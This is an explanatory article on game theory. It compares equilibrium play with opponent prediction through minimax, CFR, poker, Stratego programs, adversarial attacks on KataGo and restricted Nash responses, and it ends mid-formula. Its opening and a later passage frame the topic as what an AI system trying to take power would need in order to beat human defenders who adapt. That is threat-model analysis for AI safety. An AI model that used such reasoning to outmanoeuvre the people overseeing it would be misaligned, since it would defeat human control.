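# Equilibrium play and opponent prediction as ways to beat defenders who adapt

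## What are equilibrium play and exploitative play?

Equilibrium play and exploitative play are two ways of choosing moves against an opponent who can respond. A player who aims for equilibrium looks for a strategy that the opponent can't take advantage of, so it doesn't need to predict their reply. An exploitative player predicts what this particular opponent will do and chooses whatever does best if the prediction is right. Both ideas come from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do.

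The distinction bears on whether an AI system that tried to take power would need to predict how people respond. People would change their plans as the system changed its own. If it must predict their responses, its prospects depend on how well it understands people and how much of their behaviour it has seen. If some strategy works whatever people do, being hard to predict protects them much less. Here, the attacker is the side that tries to change who holds power (or some other asset), and the defender is the side that tries to prevent that change. An adaptive defender changes its behaviour in response to what the attacker does, or to what it expects the attacker to do.

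### Games, strategies and payoffs

In game theory, a game has two or more players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff for each outcome, which is a number for how much that player values it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes games from ordinary choices under uncertainty. A farmer deciding when to sow can plan around the odds of different weather, because the weather does not depend on her plans. But a chess player who treats her opponent's moves as a matter of odds in the same way will do badly, because her opponent is also thinking about what she will do.

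A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation where she might have to choose. In chess it would cover every position she could meet, while in one round of rock-paper-scissors it is just the choice of rock, paper or scissors. A player using a mixed strategy picks among pure strategies at random with set probabilities, as when someone tosses a coin to decide between two moves. The value of a mixed strategy is its average payoff, weighted by probability. A best response is a strategy that gives the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the opponent.

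In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern recommended the minimax rule for these games, which is to choose the strategy whose worst case is least bad. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In two-player zero-sum games, the minimax strategies are the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies. Equilibrium play means playing one of these strategies, though finding one in a large game can take a lot of computation.

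Equilibrium play secures a player the value of the game, which may be a loss. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2016) illustrates this with a stylised penalty kick. If kicker and goalkeeper both go left, the kicker scores half the time; if both go right, she scores 80% of the time; if they go opposite ways, she always scores. Her equilibrium strategy is to kick left with probability 2/7 and right with probability 5/7, which scores six times in seven whichever way he dives. He can hold her to that rate by diving left with probability 2/7, so even a goalkeeper who plays perfectly concedes six penalties in seven.

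### Rock-paper-scissors with numbers

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through completely. Score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The payoffs to the player who picks the row are then:

| | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper | Opponent: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose the player shows each hand a third of the time, at random. Whatever hand the opponent picks, the player wins a third of the rounds, loses a third and ties a third, for an average of 0. Since this is true for each hand, it is also true for any mixture of hands and any method the opponent uses to choose among them. The even mix is the game's only equilibrium. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) points out its drawback, which is that a player who sticks to it can neither lose nor win on average. *In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form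 Games* (2024) gives the extreme example of an opponent who always shows rock. The even mix still averages 0 against this opponent, while paper would win every round.

An opponent with a milder weakness might play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, so it averages 0.50 − 0.25 = +0.25 points a round. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and over a thousand rounds it should earn about 250 points more than the even mix.

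But a player who always shows paper loses every round once the opponent switches to scissors. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article about a chess program meant to exploit human habits, gives the general rule that to exploit someone, you have to become exploitable yourself. If there is a chance q that the opponent has already switched to scissors, always-paper averages 0.25(1 − q) − q, or 0.25 − 1.25q. This beats the even mix only if q is below one in five, so she must be more than 80% confident that the opponent hasn't switched.

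Game theorists measure the danger with a quantity called exploitability. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, define it as

ε(σ) = v(BR(σ), σ) − v*,

where σ is the player's strategy, BR(σ) the opponent's best response to it, v the opponent's average payoff and v* what the opponent would get at equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors v* is 0. The even mix therefore has an exploitability of 0, the rock-heavy opponent 0.25, and always-paper a full 1. In-between choices exist. Someone who tosses a coin each round between paper and the even mix earns +0.125 against the rock-heavy opponent and has an exploitability of 0.5.

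The discussion so far has assumed that the player knows her opponent's habits. In practice she has to estimate them, and the estimate is her opponent model. The simplest model counts how often the opponent has made each move. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in a hundred rounds. If those counts are read as probabilities, the best response is scissors, with an expected payoff of +0.35 a round. But counting ignores order. An opponent who keeps repeating rock, paper, scissors in that order produces even counts, yet a player who notices the sequence can beat him every time.

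Real opponents do have habits of this sort. Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors*, had 31 pairs of people play 480 games each. Just over half of the players chose rock most often, and a simple statistical model based only on recent games predicted most players' next hand more accurately than the one in three expected by chance. Playing face to face gives opponents more information to use. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) notes that players may know each other's past matches and give themselves away with small physical tells.

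A program can exploit such habits. In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) had people play against a small learning program that predicted each next hand from the previous two rounds. Among the 298 people who finished 300 rounds and seemed to be paying attention, wins minus losses averaged −15.4. Somebody playing the even mix would average 0, with luck typically moving a single match by about 14 points either way, so many individuals did fine even though the group as a whole clearly lost. Arai and colleagues also found that players abruptly changed the rule of thumb they were using, and that these changes coincided with a sharp recovery against the program, whose model of them was now out of date.

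Contests between programs give the cleanest comparison of the two approaches. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) used 43 programs, most of them from tournaments held around 2000, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Against this field the even mix averaged 0, as it must, and always-rock averaged about −610. The best predictor, Greenberg, averaged +288, and no program in the field beat it by more than about four points a match. Greenberg achieved this high average at little apparent risk, but it was helped by deliberately weak entries that the organisers had included, such as one that only ever plays rock. Against a field of even mixers, Greenberg would have averaged 0.

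### What each approach has to know

A player may know four things about a contest: the rules, including the outcome of each combination of moves; the moves open to the opponent; the opponent's goals; and the opponent's likely choices. People often fail to distinguish these when they say that someone "understands" an adversary, but equilibrium play and exploitative play differ in which of these they require.

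A player can work out an equilibrium strategy for a two-player zero-sum game from the rules and the opponent's available moves. For example, anyone can work out the even mix from the payoff table above without having met the opponent. The player doesn't need separate information about the opponent's goals, because his payoffs are hers with the sign reversed. If he actually wants something other than to beat her, he may choose replies that hurt her less, but no reply can push her average below the value of the game, provided she has her own payoffs right.

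A mistake about the available moves is more serious, because the equilibrium guarantee covers only the opponent moves considered in calculating the strategy. Suppose the opponent turns out to have a fourth hand that beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. The even mix of rock, paper and scissors, which was unexploitable in the original game, loses to this hand two-thirds of the time and beats it one-third of the time, for an average of −1/3 a round.

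Players can know the rules of a game and still lack information. A poker player cannot see her opponent's cards, but she knows which cards are in the deck, so she can work out how likely each hand is, and equilibrium play can take those odds into account. In many real conflicts, the players don't know the odds. Karlin and Peres mention the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States had to decide whether to bomb missile sites without knowing whether nuclear warheads were there.

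Exploitative play also requires knowing the opponent's likely choices, which are hard to learn. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) says that modelling methods typically rely on domain expertise, records of past play, and many observations of the current opponent, and that these are often unavailable. Even with data, the model can be wrong. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes opponents who improve, adapt to the player, or play badly at first as bait and then punish attempts to exploit them. Small samples can also mislead, since an opponent who chooses at random will sometimes play rock six times in ten.

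This division depends on the game being zero-sum. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard counterexample is the stag hunt. Two hunters have lost sight of each other, and each must either keep hunting a deer, which takes both of them, or settle for a hare, which takes one. Each hunter gets 2 from a shared deer, 1 from a hare, and 0 from hunting deer alone. Both hunting the deer is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares. Even a hunter who knows the rules, the moves and her partner's goals perfectly cannot tell from these which equilibrium they are in, so she also needs to know what he is likely to do, because she gets nothing if she hunts the deer while he hunts a hare. A struggle over power need not be zero-sum either, since both sides may prefer almost any settlement to mutual ruin, and prediction matters again wherever they share an interest of that kind.

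### Reacting and anticipating

Defenders can react to an attack, as when a bank changes its locks after a break-in, or anticipate one, as when it posts a guard before anyone has tried the door. The two are easy to confuse. Game theory makes a similar distinction between dynamic games, in which later players see what earlier ones did, and static games, in which everyone chooses without knowing the others' choices.

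The University of Tokyo's *Development of High-speed Robots and its Applications* describes the extreme case of a reacting opponent, a rock-paper-scissors robot that wins 100% of the time. It uses high-speed vision and a very fast mechanical hand to respond to the human's hand as it takes shape, so it needs no opponent model. The human can predict perfectly that the robot will show whatever beats her, but she still loses. Playing the even mix doesn't help her either, because the robot responds to the hand she actually shows. Letting one side see the other's move in time to respond changes the rules, and it lowers the value of the game to the human from 0 to −1.

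A player can sometimes reveal her strategy without losing anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a zero-sum game in which the first player has three options. Depending on the opponent's reply, the first option gives her 1, 3 or 6; the second gives her 7, 5 or 5; and the third gives her 3, 4 or 10. The worst outcomes are 1, 5 and 3, so she should choose the second option. She can announce it in advance, because no reply leaves her with less than 5 and no other strategy guarantees her more. An attacker in a similar position does not need secrecy or prediction.

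A defender who reacts to the attacker's moves can also learn from them what the attacker knows. In a game described by Karlin and Peres, a coin toss selects one of two payoff tables. Only one player sees the coin, but she has to move first. If she picks the better row for the selected table, her choice reveals the coin toss, her opponent responds accordingly, and she averages 3. She can average 5 by ignoring what she knows. The Allies faced the same difficulty in the Second World War after breaking the German Enigma cipher, since acting on a decoded message could show the Germans that the cipher had been broken.

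An anticipating defender must act before seeing anything, so he relies on a belief about the attacker, which she can try to guess and exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, if the defender expects rock, he will show paper, so the attacker should show scissors. If he has anticipated that too, he will show rock, and she should show paper. Iocaine Powder, the program that won the first of the tournaments that Lanctot and colleagues drew on, used this kind of reasoning. It derived six strategies from each of its predictions, for different depths of second-guessing, and played whichever had the best record in the match so far.

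## What does equilibrium play guarantee, and how is it found?

The guarantee behind equilibrium play in two-player zero-sum games comes from the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 for games in which each side has a finite number of pure strategies. Let x be a mixed strategy for the first player, y a mixed strategy for the second, and u(x, y) the first player's average payoff. Then

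max_x min_y u(x, y) = min_y max_x u(x, y) = v.

On the left-hand side, the first player commits to her probabilities, and the second player, knowing them, picks the reply that minimises her payoff. On the right-hand side, he commits first and she replies. Moving second can't hurt a player, so the left-hand side is never larger than the right. Von Neumann showed that when players can randomise, both sides equal the same number, v, called the value of the game. A player can therefore publish her probabilities without loss, as long as her opponent doesn't see which move she draws.

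The exploitability of the first player's strategy x is v − min_y u(x, y). A common summary measure, NashConv, adds the two players' exploitabilities, and Caen and colleagues halve it to get the average per player. Programs for large games rarely reach zero exploitability, so researchers settle for an ε-equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy.

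### A perfect strategy that loses

Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, uses a deck of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts in one chip and gets one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. If she checks, the second player can check or bet. A player who faces a bet can call it or fold, and if nobody folds, the higher card wins.

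One of the first player's equilibrium strategies is to check every hand. If her opponent then bets, she calls with the king, calls one time in three with the queen, and folds the jack. His equilibrium strategy after a check is to bet with the king, check with the queen, and bluff with the jack one time in three. The six possible deals are equally likely, and they turn out like this:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result, in chips |
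|---|---|---|
| King | Queen | +1 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Jack | Queen | −1 |

The results add up to −1/3, so she loses 1/18 of a chip a hand on average. No other strategy would guarantee her a better average. An attacker in the first player's seat could therefore play perfectly and still lose over time.

He bluffs at a rate that leaves her nothing to gain by calling more or less often. When she has the queen and he bets, he has the king three times as often as the jack. Calling therefore averages ¾ × (−2) + ¼ × (+2) = −1, the same as folding.

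In rock-paper-scissors the even mix never profits from an opponent's mistakes, but equilibrium strategies in richer games sometimes do. Suppose the second player bets every queen. The first player now wins 2 chips instead of 1 when she holds the king against his queen, and nothing else changes. Her average rises from −1/18 to +1/9, even if she doesn't notice the mistake. Other mistakes don't raise her average. If he never bluffs, she still averages −1/18, although she could break even if she spotted the habit and folded her queens whenever he bet. Larger games offer many more chances to make mistakes that equilibrium play profits from, so a program can aim only at equilibrium and still beat good players by a wide margin.

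### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand. For larger card games, programs often use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program plays both sides itself, so it needs no record of any opponent, but it needs the rules in a form it can run millions of times.

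CFR organises its records by information set, meaning everything a player knows at the moment she has to choose. "I have the queen, I checked, and he bet" is one information set, because she can't tell whether he has the king or the jack. For every action at every information set, the program stores a running total of regret and a running total of how much it has used that action. Each pass through the game has four steps:

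1. The program works out what each action would earn on average from that point if both players otherwise kept to their current strategies.
2. It subtracts what the player's current mix of actions earns there. The difference is her regret for not having taken that action.
3. It multiplies the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would bring her to that point, and adds the product to the running total.
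4. For the next pass, it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. Actions with negative totals get probability zero, and if no total is positive, every action gets the same probability.

For action a at information set I, the program adds r(I, a) = π(I) × [u(I, a) − u(I)], where π(I) is the probability from step 3.

Suppose that on the first pass of Kuhn poker both players make every decision by tossing a coin. The first player has the queen, has checked, and faces a bet. Her opponent is as likely to have the jack as the king, so calling averages 0 and folding averages −1, while her coin toss averages −½. Her regret is +½ for calling and −½ for folding. She gets the queen a third of the time and he bets half the time, so the program multiplies these regrets by 1/6 and adds +1/12 and −1/12 to the totals. On the next pass she always calls. If she keeps calling, he does better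 if he stops bluffing. Once he bets only with the king, she loses 2 chips by calling and 1 by folding, so her regret shifts back towards folding.

The two strategies can go on chasing each other in this way. In most versions of CFR the current strategies never settle at an equilibrium, as *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) points out, but their average over all the passes does. The reason takes only a few lines. Suppose that, looking back over all the passes, neither player could have gained more than ε a round by using the best single strategy throughout. Call the first player's average result ū and the two average strategies x̄ and ȳ. Then

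max_x u(x, ȳ) ≤ ū + ε and min_y u(x̄, y) ≥ ū − ε.

By the minimax theorem, the first player's best reply to any strategy earns her at least v, so ū + ε ≥ v. Therefore min_y u(x̄, y) ≥ v − 2ε, which means her average strategy is at most 2ε exploitable. The same argument works for the second player's average strategy.

Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that after T passes, a player's average regret is at most Δ|I|√|A|/√T, where Δ is the range of payoffs, |I| the number of her information sets and |A| the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving this bound takes four times as many passes. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) notes that the bound makes CFR an "anytime" method, since someone who stops it early still has an approximate equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes CFR+, a faster variant that resets negative totals to zero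 after every pass and gives later passes more weight in the average. In practice its error falls roughly in proportion to 1/T, so twice as many passes roughly halve it. Plain CFR also tends to do better than its worst-case bound, according to *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025).

The results are practically exact for small games. Caen and colleagues ran CFR for a million passes on Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game with 936 information sets, and got exploitability below one millionth. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has nearly 10¹⁸ game states. This was too many for Zinkevich and colleagues to handle directly, so they grouped similar hands together to make a smaller game with about 1.65 × 10¹² states, and ran two billion passes in under 14 days on four processors. A perfect opponent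 within the smaller game could win 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy, while a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

That figure applies only to the simplified game. In the full game, an opponent can distinguish hands that the program treats as the same, and Zinkevich and colleagues warn that low exploitability in the simplified game doesn't rule out a counter-strategy from outside it. The simplification remained until 2015, when a University of Alberta group presented Cepheus, a program for the full two-player limit game. A perfect counter-strategy would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against Cepheus. The proof behind these results holds only for two-player, zero-sum games, so it doesn't cover tables of three or more players.

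### Self-play in Stratego

In Stratego, two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces, then try to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. Each side has over 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em, so no computer could store a regret total for every information set.

Programs for games of this size replace the table with a neural network and train it by self-play. The network plays against itself, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. This process can cycle between strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a network that has drifted towards rock learns paper to beat itself, then scissors, then rock again. CFR deals with this by averaging, but averaging a large network's strategies over a whole training run is cumbersome.

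The company DeepMind found a way round this for its program DeepNash, which Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) present in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Their method changes the rewards during training. Each player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than a reference strategy does, and gains when the opponent strays from his own reference in the same way:

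modified reward = r − η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η log(π′(a′)/π′_ref(a′)).

Here r is the real reward, π(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a, η is the size of the penalty, and the primed terms belong to the opponent. With this change, learning settles at a fixed point instead of circling. The fixed point isn't yet an equilibrium of the real game, so the program makes it the new reference strategy and starts again. Repeating this produces fixed points that provably converge to an equilibrium, at least in the idealised version without a neural network.

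DeepNash didn't look ahead during play or keep an explicit estimate of the opponent's hidden pieces. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and placed third in the site's rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give reasons to discount that result. Most strong players had already left Gravon, and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and keep using it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the top-ranked players who played it won.

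Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos. One of its networks arranges the pieces and another chooses moves, and both learn purely from self-play. Early in training, the program changes its strategy in large steps and is pulled strongly towards random play. Both the steps and the pull get smaller as training goes on. Relaxing the pull too quickly gave fast early gains but left the program predictable and often easy to exploit. A third network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos draws about a thousand possible arrangements from these estimates, plays each candidate move forward up to 40 turns, and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did best.

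The third network learned from Ataraxos's own games, so it estimates which pieces Ataraxos would have in those places and contains no information about people. Replacing its estimates with those for an opponent who moves at random lowered the program's rating only from 2,218 to 2,148. Removing the rule that keeps the final choice close to the move network's output lowered the rating to 1,733, well below the 2,095 that the move network achieves without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had started to exploit quirks of its simulated opponent that other opponents don't have.

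Training Ataraxos took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. DeepNash used about 5.5 billion games, and Sokota and colleagues estimated its cost at $3 million to $4.5 million, relying partly on a DeepNash developer's memory. Ataraxos then played a 20-game match over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and return to it in every later game. He won one game, drew four and lost fifteen. Visitors to the 2025 world championship played another 40 games against the program and won two.

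Ataraxos's lead was smaller in Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side. The full program beat Niemeijer by 31 wins to 14, with 5 draws, after he had played 50 games against a version of it without search. Good play in both Barrage and standard Stratego involves a lot of randomness, so even a much stronger player loses some games.

These matches are the best evidence that a program can beat expert, adaptive humans at a complicated game without having studied any of them. They don't show how exploitable Ataraxos is. Computing that would require finding a perfect counter-strategy, which Perolat and colleagues describe as intractable in Stratego. The practical alternative is to train another program to look for a counter-strategy.

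### The hole in KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this for Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play and plays far better than any human. They had reason to expect it to hold up, because idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, and *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* had argued that cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A fade as players get stronger.

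Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. The adversary could also query KataGo's network for its response in any position, and it used those responses when looking ahead. It was therefore an exploitative player with a very good opponent model. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. After they blocked that strategy and repeated the training, a second adversary learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring.

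KataGo's strength depends partly on how many positions it examines per move, called "visits". At 4,096 visits, where it is already much stronger than the best humans, it lost over 97% of its games to the second adversary. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. During most of a losing game, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99%, often until one move before the capture.

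The adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Training it took a copy of KataGo and a great deal of computing, about 14% of what went into KataGo itself. A Go expert on the team then learned its strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, without a copy of the program or any computer help.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with the ring attack under way. The new versions almost always beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against a patched version at 4,096 visits.

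Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They began with later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more such positions. They also ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. Lastly, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case the original type was to blame. New or retrained adversaries beat all of them:

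| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision-transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% result came from a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones and the rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All the other adversaries in the table used variants of the ring attack. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary behind the 81% result won only 4% of its games at 4,096 visits, and its training had stalled. But it had used less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it beat at 512 visits. Defending against any one known adversary was easy, but the protection didn't carry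 over to the next one.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since the vision-transformer program had it too. Self-play gives a program little incentive to explore odd positions, because its opponent always has the same strength and habits. The program can settle on a way of judging whether stones are safe that works in those games but fails on large rings. Neither copy has learned to attack a ring, so the program gets no practice at defending one.

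CFR avoids this problem in games small enough for it. The weight in step 3 leaves out the player's own probability of reaching a position, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that this keeps the program learning even at positions it rarely reaches. An equilibrium strategy needs good replies to moves that no sensible opponent would make, because an opponent who knows the strategy may make them. Ordinary self-play gives a network very little data about such moves. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest that methods closer to DeepNash's might fix this weakness, though neither group tested this on Go.

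Searching for weaknesses may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that looks for situations in which a program fails, without training an adversary. If an AI attacker relied on a fixed strategy learned by self-play, defenders with a copy could use tools like these to search it for weaknesses. The attacker could do the same to any automated defence.

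If an adversary beats a program, the program is at least that exploitable, but an adversary's failure is weak evidence that the program is hard to exploit. Go players had used KataGo heavily since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring attack before their program found it. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness in Ataraxos, while the adversary that beat KataGo trained for the equivalent of six years on one graphics processor.

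## What does predicting the opponent gain, and what does it risk?

The adversary that beat KataGo could query a copy of KataGo for its reply in any position. Players rarely have a copy of their opponent to query. Usually they have a record of the opponent's past choices and must use it to predict what the opponent will do in situations that may never have come up before.

### Building an opponent model

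The most direct way to predict an opponent is to count its past actions. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, modelled seven programs that play two-player limit Texas hold'em. They counted how often each program chose each action at each information set and used those frequencies as its predicted probabilities. They grouped similar hands to cut the game to about 6.45 billion states. Where they had never seen a program act, they assumed it would call.

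Johanson and colleagues typically needed five million hands to model a program's play. The best data came from games against a crude player that called and raised at random, because it drew the program into many different situations. They needed considerably more hands when the program played against itself or against near-equilibrium opponents. Watching only an opponent's ordinary games reveals little about how it would respond to unusual play.

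Counting does badly when there is little to count. Suppose that in Kuhn poker the second player has held the jack three times after a check, and has bluffed every time. Counting predicts that he will always bluff. A Bayesian player instead starts with probabilities for several types of opponent, and updates them according to how well each type explains what she has seen. Say she gives a 90% chance to a sound player, who bluffs one time in three, and 10% to a wild one, who always bluffs. Three bluffs in a row have a probability of 1/27 for the sound player and 1 for the wild one, so the probability that he is wild rises to

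0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/27) = 0.75.

Weighting the two bluffing rates by these probabilities gives a predicted rate of about 83%. Johanson and Bowling (2009) point out in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that even a complicated set of beliefs reduces to a single predicted strategy in this way, and for one more hand her best play is to respond to that strategy. If she has no particular types in mind, she can use a Dirichlet prior, which works like a set of imaginary observations. With five imaginary jacks, bluffed at the equilibrium rate, her prediction after the three real bluffs would fall to (5/3 + 3)/8, or 58%.

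A neural network can learn which patterns matter by training on many opponents. StratFormer, built by Caen and colleagues, is a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. At each decision it receives 25 numbers, 15 of which record how often the opponent has folded, called and raised so far in five kinds of situation. It learned to predict the actions of 50 artificial opponents. The network stays fixed during play against a new opponent, but its predictions shift as the recorded frequencies change.

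A program with a model of the opponent finds the best response by working backwards from the ends of the game. At each of the player's information sets, it weights each hand the opponent could hold by the chance that the deal and the opponent's predicted choices would lead there, then picks the action with the highest average payoff. If the second player bets every king and 83% of jacks, a bet means a jack about 45% of the time. Calling with the queen then loses 0.18 chips on average, while folding loses 1, so the first player should always call. Johanson and Bowling could compute a best response for the grouped hold'em game in about ten minutes, while an approximate equilibrium took them up to ten hours.

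### Brittle replies

Johanson and colleagues measured winnings in millibets, or thousandths of a small bet per hand. Against a very weak program called A60, their near-equilibrium program won 93 millibets, and the best response to A60 won 2,170. But this best response lost to each of the seven other programs by between 305 and 701 millibets. Over all eight opponents, including A60, it lost an average of 142 millibets.

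Small errors in the model of the opponent also reduce winnings. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1239 won 106 millibets from S1239, while the best response to S1399 won only 75 from it.

In the Kuhn poker example, the first player should call with every queen if the opponent bluffs more than one time in three, and fold every queen if the opponent bluffs less. The best response is therefore the same whether the predicted bluffing rate is 34% or 83%, but it reverses at 32%. It ignores how close the prediction is to the threshold, and it usually gives up the randomising that protected the player. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) charts best responses to several opponents in Leduc hold'em, and the most exploitable was the response to the opponent closest to equilibrium.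 A perfect counter-strategy would win 3.01 chips a hand against that response, in a game where each player puts in one chip to start.

### Feigned habits

An opponent can also deliberately teach the player a wrong model of his play. He shows a habit, waits for the player to adjust, and then exploits the adjustment. The computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm calls this the "get taught and exploited" problem.

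An opponent can set a trap for a predictor without lowering his own expected payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, he can play too much rock against someone who plays all three moves equally often and do no worse on average. In Kuhn poker, the second player can likewise never bluff against the first player's equilibrium strategy and do no worse. If the first player starts folding her queens to take advantage, the second player can start bluffing with every jack.

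Li and Huang tested this with an opponent who played a visibly flawed strategy in Leduc hold'em until the program began to exploit it, and then switched to the perfect counter-strategy. A version of the program with no limit on its exploitability lost 1.25 chips a hand on average. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test. After the switch, a program that relied on counting took about 42 hands to start beating equilibrium play again, while the paper's own program took about 12. The paper's program compares the opponent's recent choices with his long-run frequencies and returns to its near-equilibrium strategy when the two differ too much.

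### The restricted Nash response

Johanson and colleagues proposed a compromise, the restricted Nash response. The player imagines a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability p and is free to do anything otherwise, and she can't tell which is the case. She then computes an equilibrium of that game. Her side of it is the strategy σ that maximises

p × u(σ, model) + (1 − p) × min_y u(σ, y),

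where u is her average payoff and y ranges over everything the opponent could do. With p at 0 this is ordinary equilibrium play, and with p at 1 it is a best response to the model.

Against the rock-heavy opponent, who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the restricted response depends on p. If p is below 2/3, it is still the even mix, because the free part of the opponent could cancel out the habit. If p is above 8/9, it always plays paper. Between those values, it plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. This mix earns 1/6 of a point a round against the rock-heavy opponent and has an exploitability of 1/3. Tossing a coin between paper and the even mix earns only 1/8 and has an exploitability of 1/2. The restricted response does better because it drops scissors, which does worst against the habit, and keeps some rock as cover against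 an opponent who switches to scissors.

Johanson and colleagues proved that this efficiency holds in general. No strategy with equal or lower exploitability can earn more against the model than the restricted response. Such a strategy would score higher in the formula above, which the restricted response already maximizes.

The hold'em tests used a separate p for each opponent, chosen so that exploitability in the grouped game was about 100 millibets. The table compares the results, in millibets, with those of the near-equilibrium program and full best responses. The averages cover all eight programs in the test.

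| Program modelled | Equilibrium play against it | Best response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response against it | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
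| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

Each restricted response beat its target by more than equilibrium play did. Over the whole field, though, three of the seven restricted responses did slightly worse than equilibrium play, which averaged 56. Most of the benefit depends on facing the modelled opponent or one much like him. A program can partly overcome this by keeping several responses and choosing among them by their results so far. Johanson and colleagues gave one program four restricted responses to choose from, and in matches of 1,000 hands it won more than equilibrium play even against two competition programs that nobody had modelled. A program choosing among four full best responses did poorly against those two.

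The restricted response still assumes that the model is equally good everywhere. Johanson and Bowling found that with fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made it both more exploitable and less profitable. They replaced the single p with a separate weight for each information set,

P(I) = P_max × n / (n + s),

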